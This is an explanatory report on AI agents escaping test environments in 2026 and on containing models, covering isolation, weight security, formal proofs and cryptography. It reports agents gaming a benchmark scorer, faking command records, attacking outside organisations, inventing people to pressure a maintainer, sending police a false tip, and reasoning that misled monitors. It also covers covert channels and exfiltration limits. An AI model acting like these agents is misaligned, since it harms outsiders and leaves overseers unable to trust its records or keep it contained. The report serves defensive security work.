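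Recruitment through the board was very effective. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack took part. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group, though a few refused. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. An agent alone in a sandbox could not have learned anything from such an experiment, because its run would have been over.

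METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

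METR also found faked results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, which affects how far operators can trust their records. In each, an agent had made one command appear to run while another ran in its place. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The steps that set up each fake remained visible in the transcript, which may be what OpenAI means, but anyone who read only the later part could have been misled. The fakes METR noticed were small trials, and it could not rule out having missed larger ones. Operators would be wise to keep their main record of network traffic and commands on machines the agent cannot touch.

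Three people could not read this much material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. There is therefore decent independent evidence about what the agents under investigation did and why, but the explanation of how the isolation failed comes from OpenAI.

### Open doors at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

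OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in six test runs, the earliest from April. All three occurred in environments provided by Irregular, the testing company. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet open to the models.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it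 concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic first judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it changed its view in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, and had extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

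The most telling evidence came from an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous.

Biased reasoning can also defeat a monitor. Anthropic checked whether its new monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. The tools that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a set of monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. When the same faulty reasoning can mislead both the model and its monitor, they are not independent layers of security.

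The *Incident Report* from AISI, the British government's testers, describes another case. It covers 122 runs in which seven models carried out simulated attacks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. The other was among the 35 runs that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

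In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone paying attention.

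AISI stresses that this was not a sandbox escape, since the connection was open and no agent attacked AISI's own systems. It was still an escape in the broader sense, because agents acted outside what their operators had permitted. The operators had left this limit mostly unstated. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not been necessary with earlier models.

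Anthropic disclosed a milder example in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, made up tasks on random web pages and carried them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not mention forms. On 18 July the model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also reports. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

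Other Claude models in the October disclosure exploited flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach data that was for sale. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Several of these incidents involved a task that the agent could not complete as intended. OpenAI's agents had unsolvable exercises, Anthropic's models could not reach their fictional targets, and a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Checking that a task is solvable before running it takes little effort and would probably prevent many escapes. It wouldn't prevent all of them, since AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

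### Careless operation, or a limit of isolation?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the pattern across the industry is badly controlled test environments rather than escaping models. The earlier incidents it lists include a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. There is a good case for this view, since the agents at Anthropic and AISI had no barrier to break through.

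Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of security, the configuration of the environment. When it reviewed recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found models exploiting configuration mistakes, but none that broke through the boundary to outside resources. Even at OpenAI, a careful security team would have avoided the shared password and acted on the alert of 27 June.

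The failure after OpenAI's repair is harder to blame on carelessness. OpenAI had found an intrusion, rebuilt the affected server and closed the route used to gain administrator control, which is normal practice. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and 47 hours later agents were back on the internet. Over the following days, they found more flaws in the same product that its makers had not known about.

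Isolation failed again two months later, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. A research model that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not access the live internet.

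Monitoring worked far better this time and flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. The gap was a configuration mistake, so this incident fits both readings.

The two readings are closer than they look, because one can call each mistake avoidable and still expect the next operator to make another. Any large network contains mistakes, and most do no harm because nobody finds them. A more capable and persistent agent finds more of them, so the same level of care produces more escapes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what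 users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. The count includes much besides escapes, but it makes bad luck at one company an unlikely explanation.

There is strong evidence that ordinary isolation, with shared services, a permitted route out and people who look into alerts when they can, no longer reliably contains the best models. The evidence that strict isolation fails is much weaker, because none of these incidents tested it. OpenAI's account describes agents breaking out of containers and taking control of the virtual machine around a sandbox, but it does not describe any agent breaking out of a virtual machine into the hardware beneath, and no air gap was involved. A developer could still run its riskiest tests on disconnected machines with local copies of all the software they need. The tests would be less convenient and less realistic, and the developer would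 still have to decide who may carry the results out and whether to run any code among them.

Operators can also try to make agents less inclined to break out of isolation. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from its public products could cut that behaviour more than 100-fold without changing the model itself. This suggests that ordinary customers face much less risk than the July break-in might imply, and that testers should not remove such instructions without a good reason. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as orders, such as telling a model not to use the internet, because a statement that it has no access may turn out to be false.

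If the 100-fold cut had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have remained. They would have found fewer flaws and had less help, but only one agent was needed to find the exposed credentials and post them for the rest. The protection also lasts only while the operator keeps the harness in place, and testers remove such safeguards when they want to measure a model's full ability.

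Testers could get the missing evidence on strict isolation by having models try to escape. Anthropic asks its outside testers to do this before each evaluation. The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to get out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If about 3,000 attempts all failed, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate was below 1 in 1,000. That limit would apply only to that model, working alone in the harness the testers used. They would have to start again for a stronger model or for a group of agents able to share what they find.

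## Guarding model weights against the strongest attackers

When an agent escapes from its sandbox, its weights usually stay on the original servers, so its operators can still stop it by switching those servers off. They lose that option if someone copies the weights. Developers have an advantage in preventing this because very few people or programs ever need to copy the files. But the leading developers do not yet guard them well enough to keep out a determined state, and the scale used to measure their security is based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce.

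### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to some of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It could do so because the model ran on servers it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from running the model.

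Running a stolen model is cheap compared with building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for each thousand tokens it processes. At that price, $78 million would buy about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. The thief also has to know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), but an engineer can memorise that, and the weights may reveal it. By 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases that involved Meta and the French company Mistral.

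Theft also puts a copy of the model outside the rules that apply to its developer. A government can order a company to vet its customers, refuse certain requests or withdraw a model, but those orders have no effect on the stolen copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) says that a thief can also remove the model's safety training. A developer that publishes its weights likewise gives up control over who uses the model and how, though it can test the model first.

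Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in offensive skill, so someone who steals a model for hacking may get that capability only that much sooner than by waiting for an open-weight equivalent. This is a fair argument against spending billions to guard every model. It is weaker for a model that can speed up AI research, because the thief could use a lead of a few months to build a longer one. Thiergart also worries about sabotage once models can speed up research, since a rival that has already caught up may still want to damage the leader's model.

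### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes. Each class has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when its defences can probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attacker the defences should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
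| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that the strongest attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they can use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. Spread over three years, the full budget comes to about $333,000 per person per year. That is not unusually high for people with such expertise, and the main difficulty until now has been finding 1,000 of them.

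RAND's security levels are less firm than the ratings on a safe, which come from people attacking it with tools. RAND's scores for what each class of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the possible routes of attack. "SL3" therefore means that informed people expect a criminal syndicate to fail, whether or not one has tried.

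### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes engineers from AI companies, published its draft standard in March 2026. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not commit their companies to the standard.

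The draft sets out 43 controls in 10 families, all adapted to AI from NIST's general catalogues. It leaves out most of what SL5 would need, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The draft specifies windowless rooms entered through pairs of interlocking doors, and guards may have to answer an alarm within five minutes. Shielded racks cut radio emissions by a factor of ten billion, partly in case an advanced model tries to send messages by varying its computer's emissions, which would be a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

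The central measure is the *weight enclave*, an isolated network that holds the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single building and sits inside a larger network with no outside connection. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. The draft does not yet specify the limit. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could carry out a 5-terabyte model (40 trillion bits) in 67 minutes. A link capped at 1 megabit per second would need about 463 days, by which time open-weight models would probably have caught up.

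The cap also slows legitimate work. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second. If 10,000 research agents shared it, each could send about two words a second. The standard suggests removing the models' written reasoning before output leaves the enclave, or sending only broad plans for weaker models to carry out. Training across several sites is even harder, because any data above the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. In one speculative design in the standard, the sites would exchange updates once a day.

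Inside an enclave, only approved and cryptographically signed programs may run, and nobody may write code interactively. This stops an intruder from running new programs, but it also seriously hinders researchers. Someone who used to try twenty changes in an afternoon, each depending on the result of the last, would need about a month of working days if each approval took a day. Experiments that don't touch the weights can run outside the enclave with less review, so the delay falls on training, fine-tuning and the study of what happens inside a model. That last field is largely safety research.

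The standard also sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and only staff at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals. Keeping one pair on site around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees for each secure area. How much this slows research depends on how many researchers need to go in. Thiergart warns that the strict separation of information usual in American secrecy programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearance takes too long for them. Many of their technical staff are also not US citizens.

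Chips may take the longest to secure. Although AI has recently found weaknesses in some encryption, it can protect weights in storage and in transit. A chip, however, has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The standard calls for chips that decrypt the weights only internally, refuse access to the computer around them and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the neighbouring processor for part of this, and commercial makers do not promise protection against physical attack. Designers have to add these features before manufacturing starts, so a developer that filled its data centres in 2026 would have to replace the chips or keep its most sensitive models elsewhere.

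Finally, a model on a network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet. The Task Force accepts this because it has in mind a company whose most valuable model does AI research internally. Models sold to the public would stay at a lower security level.

### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with security assessments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

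That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can't see most controls. It does little to weaken the broader claim, because Anthropic has said much the same. Its August 2026 risk report claims protection only against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can protect against these attackers.

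The company already uses several of the ideas in the SL5 draft, including limits on outgoing data, two-party approval for access to weights and lists of permitted programs. In the public version of its report, the company withholds the caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, so outsiders can't judge how strong those controls are.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Compared with the December report, her guess suggests slow progress, though neither rating comes with a published method. The companies are nonetheless taking some security measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices into zones, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks.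 Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more such applicants.

The attacks are likely to get worse. Anthropic attributes this to weights being held by more computing providers, some less secure than others, and to attackers improving faster than defenders. It also expects theft to become more attractive as developers close easier routes to their models' abilities. One such route is *distillation*, training a new model on another model's answers. American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled the leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

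### When expertise is no longer scarce

RAND's classes of attacker combine expertise, money and state backing. These used to go together, since a group with a thousand experts also had plenty of money and a state behind it. With AI, a group can have the expertise without the rest, because AI makes skilled labour cheap but doesn't give anyone the power to tap undersea cables or place a spy in a chip factory.

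There are signs that this has begun. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced exploits. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer resources. But Anthropic sees only the people who use its models, and it compares criminals with what states used to do. The best state teams have AI too, and the cases don't show criminals matching them.

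But if agents could eventually supply an hour of expert work for $5, a year's work by 1,000 experts (about 2 million hours) would cost $10 million, which a large criminal group could afford. This scenario shows how the scale could fail in the future. It doesn't describe late 2026, because no test has yet shown agents matching people whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's.

A company's security level can therefore fall even if its defences don't change. SL3 is supposed to stop criminal syndicates, but a syndicate with capable AI agents is harder to stop than the kind RAND's experts had in mind in 2024. Assessors could account for this by using current models to test defences, and rating them against particular skills and resources rather than types of organisation.

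### When the agents are already inside

The scale is harder to apply to AI systems that work for the company. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and agent work, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one incident from the August risk report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check.

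Vetting makes little sense for an AI agent, which has no past employers to interview. The two-person rule depends on two people being unlikely to turn dishonest together. Copies of one model may all share the same fault, so two copies should not count as two people. The SL5 draft requires a human custodian to take part in approving operations on the weights. This is a real safeguard if the custodian understands the request, but a much weaker one if the custodian reads a summary that another agent wrote.

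Code raises the same problem, because if agents write the programs that reviewers sign for use in the enclave, a model could hide a flaw in an approved program. The signature proves only that the reviewers accepted the code, and they may not have understood it. The draft acknowledges that attackers may write code to deceive AI reviewers and that robust ways to detect such code do not yet exist.

### Would SL5 hold?

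The best argument for SL5 is that some of its limits don't require defenders to outwit the attacker. An agent that controls every computer in an enclave can't send 40 trillion bits through a one-megabit-per-second link in a week, provided the limit is enforced by separate hardware that software can't adjust. With so few exits, staff can check each one closely, and an attacker who needs months to get the data out has to stay hidden throughout. Taking the weights out on a drive would still require a human accomplice.

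An attacker who can run code beside the weights might weaken the cap's protection by storing each number less precisely, which shrinks the file but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. A fourfold reduction would cut the 463 days to 116, less than AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, so engineers should set the cap for the compressed file. The cap also protects only large secrets, and a valuable research idea may fit in a few lines of code. Distillation also needs less data than stealing the weights, since Anthropic's definition of a successful attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts. At 100 kilobytes each, these would cross the one-megabit link in a little over two hours.

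Other parts of SL5 are likely to become outdated sooner. Software barriers depend on zero-days being hard to find, and vetting depends on few people being able and willing to do harm. The physical limits seem likely to hold against much better hackers than today's, while the software and personnel controls need regular retesting against the newest models. No one has built a complete SL5 facility and attacked it. Even Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, thinks that no design can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and she sees strong security as a way to gain time.

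Time may be the bigger problem. SL5 was meant for a situation in which AI systems have begun to automate AI research, but on its current path it seems likely to arrive after that has started, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page of the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force.

### What only a government can supply

A company can pay for guards and better software, but it can't collect intelligence on which foreign agency is planning to steal from it. In the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, recommends that American intelligence agencies study threats to AI companies and give key staff clearances to see the findings. The agencies would also attack the companies' systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. These exercises would imitate a state attacker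 better than commercial testers can, and would replace some of the expert opinion behind the ratings with evidence.

Staff vetting is another gap. The SL5 draft bases its questionnaire on the US government's form, but private investigators can check the answers only against sources legally open to them. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff. Only legislators can change that, and Nevo points to the nuclear industry as a precedent for special rules. Government vetting is not foolproof either, since Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency.

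Governments also control equipment and sites. Only the US government and its contractors can use the strongest American network encryptors and the government's programme of trusted chip factories. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The proposed solution is a set of government-owned data centres, run jointly with companies as the national laboratories are, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

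Companies are unlikely to spend that much on their own because, according to Nevo, most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and a developer that pays for strong security will fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic's conduct fits this account. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had recognised that some safeguards, such as those against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but sets out Anthropic's own commitments separately. Mowshowitz finds it odd that a company would not try very hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and that the government should require it.

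Nevo suggested starting with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. A year later, after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* was still recommending that the White House launch such a pilot to find out whether the measures work and what they cost.

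## What proofs and cryptography can guarantee

Most defences weaken as attackers improve, but a cap on how much data can leave a building each second works against a brilliant attacker as well as a mediocre one. A mathematical proof also holds however ingenious the attacker is. Engineers can prove useful things about particular programs, provided that the hardware behaves as they assumed and that they specified the right behaviour. Cryptography offers a weaker guarantee than its reputation suggests, because most of it relies on problems that people have tried and failed to solve. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems made progress on some of these problems.

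### Why nobody can build a perfect harm-checker

The most ambitious mathematical safeguard would be a program that could determine, for any other program, whether running it would harm people. Operators could then run the harmless programs and block the rest. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that nobody can write such a program.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the *halting problem*. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever on that input.

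Suppose someone had nevertheless written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R harms people when given input D. For any program T and input I, we could then use the following construction.

1. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
2. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful step. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
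3. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.

The checker would solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available.

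### What the impossibility proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but proofs about a given program, or even about a very large family of them, are still possible. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case, which covers 24¹⁰ (about 63 trillion) programs, with a computer-checked proof.

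The theorem also concerns a checker that never wrongly accepts or rejects a program. An operator can instead use a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict, and refuse to run any program it can't clear. Linux already does this with small programs that users load into its kernel. A verifier rejects any program that it can't show will finish and stay within its permitted memory. It rejects some harmless programs, which their authors then rewrite.

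Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions are useless for a superintelligence, because it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input to help with problems like epidemics. They have a point about open-ended agents. A coding agent, for example, continually writes and runs new programs, and nobody can prove in advance what all of them will do.

But operators can confine a program without predicting what it will do. The paper defines containment as blocking harmful actions while allowing all others, so a sealed environment that lets nothing out doesn't count. The proof also assumes that the program can take a harmful action, which is what a sealed environment is supposed to prevent. The argument is a good reason to give up on perfect filtering of an AI system's actions, but it has no bearing on whether a system could escape a particular sealed environment.

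### Proving that one program is correct

In *formal verification*, engineers write a specification in logic, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. A flaw in a shared kernel can let an agent escape its container, and a proof of this kind rules out that route.

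The kernel has also withstood attack in practice. In a project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, professional hackers received full control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. They failed to break out of the compartment.

A proof covers a model of the machine, however, and the real processor may behave differently. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that let programs read off-limits memory by exploiting side effects of how processors speed up their work. The seL4 developers had to add a workaround for affected processors, although nothing was wrong with their proof. The proof also doesn't cover covert channels that use timing.

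The specification can be wrong too. Suppose engineers prove that a sorting program meets its specification, but the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to notice, but similar ones are much harder to notice in the specification for a network service with hundreds of functions.

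In OpenAI's July escape, for example, the network filter worked as its operators intended, so a proof that it followed its rules would have been correct but would not have stopped the break-in. Trying to prove that agents in separate sandboxes could not exchange messages would have been far more useful, because any serious attempt would have failed and might have drawn attention to the folder names on the package server. A proof about software also cannot stop an employee from approving the wrong request.

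### Provably safe systems, and who writes the proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this method to advanced AI as a whole by building AI systems and the infrastructure around them to provably satisfy requirements people have set. An AI system would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends meets these requirements. A simple program would check the proof before the action was carried out, so nobody would have to understand how the AI system works.

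Proofs are attractive as a safeguard because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Even a very clever system can't make a sound checker accept a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that relying on such proofs is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AI.

The weak point is the claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. For digital systems this is often true. An engineer can state exactly what it means for a program to stay out of a region of memory, but nobody can state as precisely what it means for an email not to manipulate its reader. The approach therefore suits narrow rules, such as requiring two valid approvals for any operation on the weights, much better than a general rule against harm.

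The main practical objection to formal proofs used to be their cost, and AI is weakening that objection. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a major result in theoretical computer science that an internal Claude model discovered. It comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI released a Lean proof of a similar result. Lean can also express proofs about software, so much of this ability should carry over to verifying programs.

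The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, or about 40,000 hours, which would cost $4 million at $100 an hour. If agents could do the same work for $5 an hour, it would cost $200,000, which any AI company could afford for each important component. At the same rate per line, Linux, with around 40 million lines of code, would still cost over $900 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, since the parts of a large system interact and nobody designed Linux with proofs in mind. Developers could reasonably start with the small programs that enforce boundaries, such as the software that runs virtual machines, the network filter and the package server.

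AI reduces the work of writing a specification without making the specification easier to trust. Mathematicians can state the 3-SAT result in a line or two and agree on what it means. The specification of a package server might run to thousands of lines, and if an agent writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification and notice what is missing. Operators would also want several independently written proof-checkers, because an agent that found a bug in the only one could get it to accept a proof of any claim, including a false one.

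### Problems that people believe are hard

Cryptographers also use the word "proof", but usually for something weaker. *Public-key cryptography* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a software maker sign a program so that others can check it is genuine. RSA, one of the oldest such systems, relies on a problem that seems to be very hard: recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem, the *discrete logarithm*, which amounts to finding how many times someone applied a known operation.

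Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Any such proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, because a solution to either one is easy to check. Cryptographers typically prove that breaking a system would require solving some underlying problem. Their confidence that this problem is hard comes from decades of failed attempts by very good mathematicians. Those failures are respectable evidence about what humans can do, but they may not show what a highly capable AI system could do.

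A cryptographic system can be faulty even when the mathematical problem beneath it is hard. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents propose many attacks on published designs, tested each attack exactly, and reviewed the survivors themselves. Eight designs failed at settings or claims that their own designers had stated. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* traces every failure to the layer above the underlying assumption, not to the assumption itself. In one electronic voting scheme, for example, voters under coercion could no longer hide how they had voted.

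### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved one of the assumptions that researchers use to judge which problems are hard. 3-SAT is a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variable settings, at least one of which must hold. The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps.

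The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Each added variable would then multiply the work by at least a fixed factor on average. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow. As *n* grows, the factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any *c*, so the hypothesis and a stronger version of it are both false.

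The speedup may appear only at very large sizes. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction at 65,536 variables is 4/4 = 1, so the formula gives no improvement over trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of *n* only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The real constant may differ, but the formula alone gives no reason to expect faster codebreaking at practical sizes.

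Many results about other problems assumed the hypothesis, including lower limits on the time needed to find groups of mutually connected points in a network. Those results are no longer supported, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The algorithm does not improve on existing methods for some well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

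The refutation doesn't break any encryption in use. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, since mathematicians had long known ways to factor numbers in less than exponential time. No such general method is known for elliptic curves, which is why they can use 256-bit keys where RSA needs about 3,000 bits.

*Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that in late October researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential method for computing elliptic-curve discrete logarithms on ordinary computers. This undermines an argument for short keys, but a subexponential formula doesn't establish how much computation it would take to break a real 256-bit key.

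### The November lattice results

Large quantum computers would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments and companies have been moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which should resist such computers. NIST's main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice schemes usually rely on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker must recover a set of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Without the errors, the attacker could solve the equations with basic algebra.

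The NIST standards use *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. It would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard keys this way.

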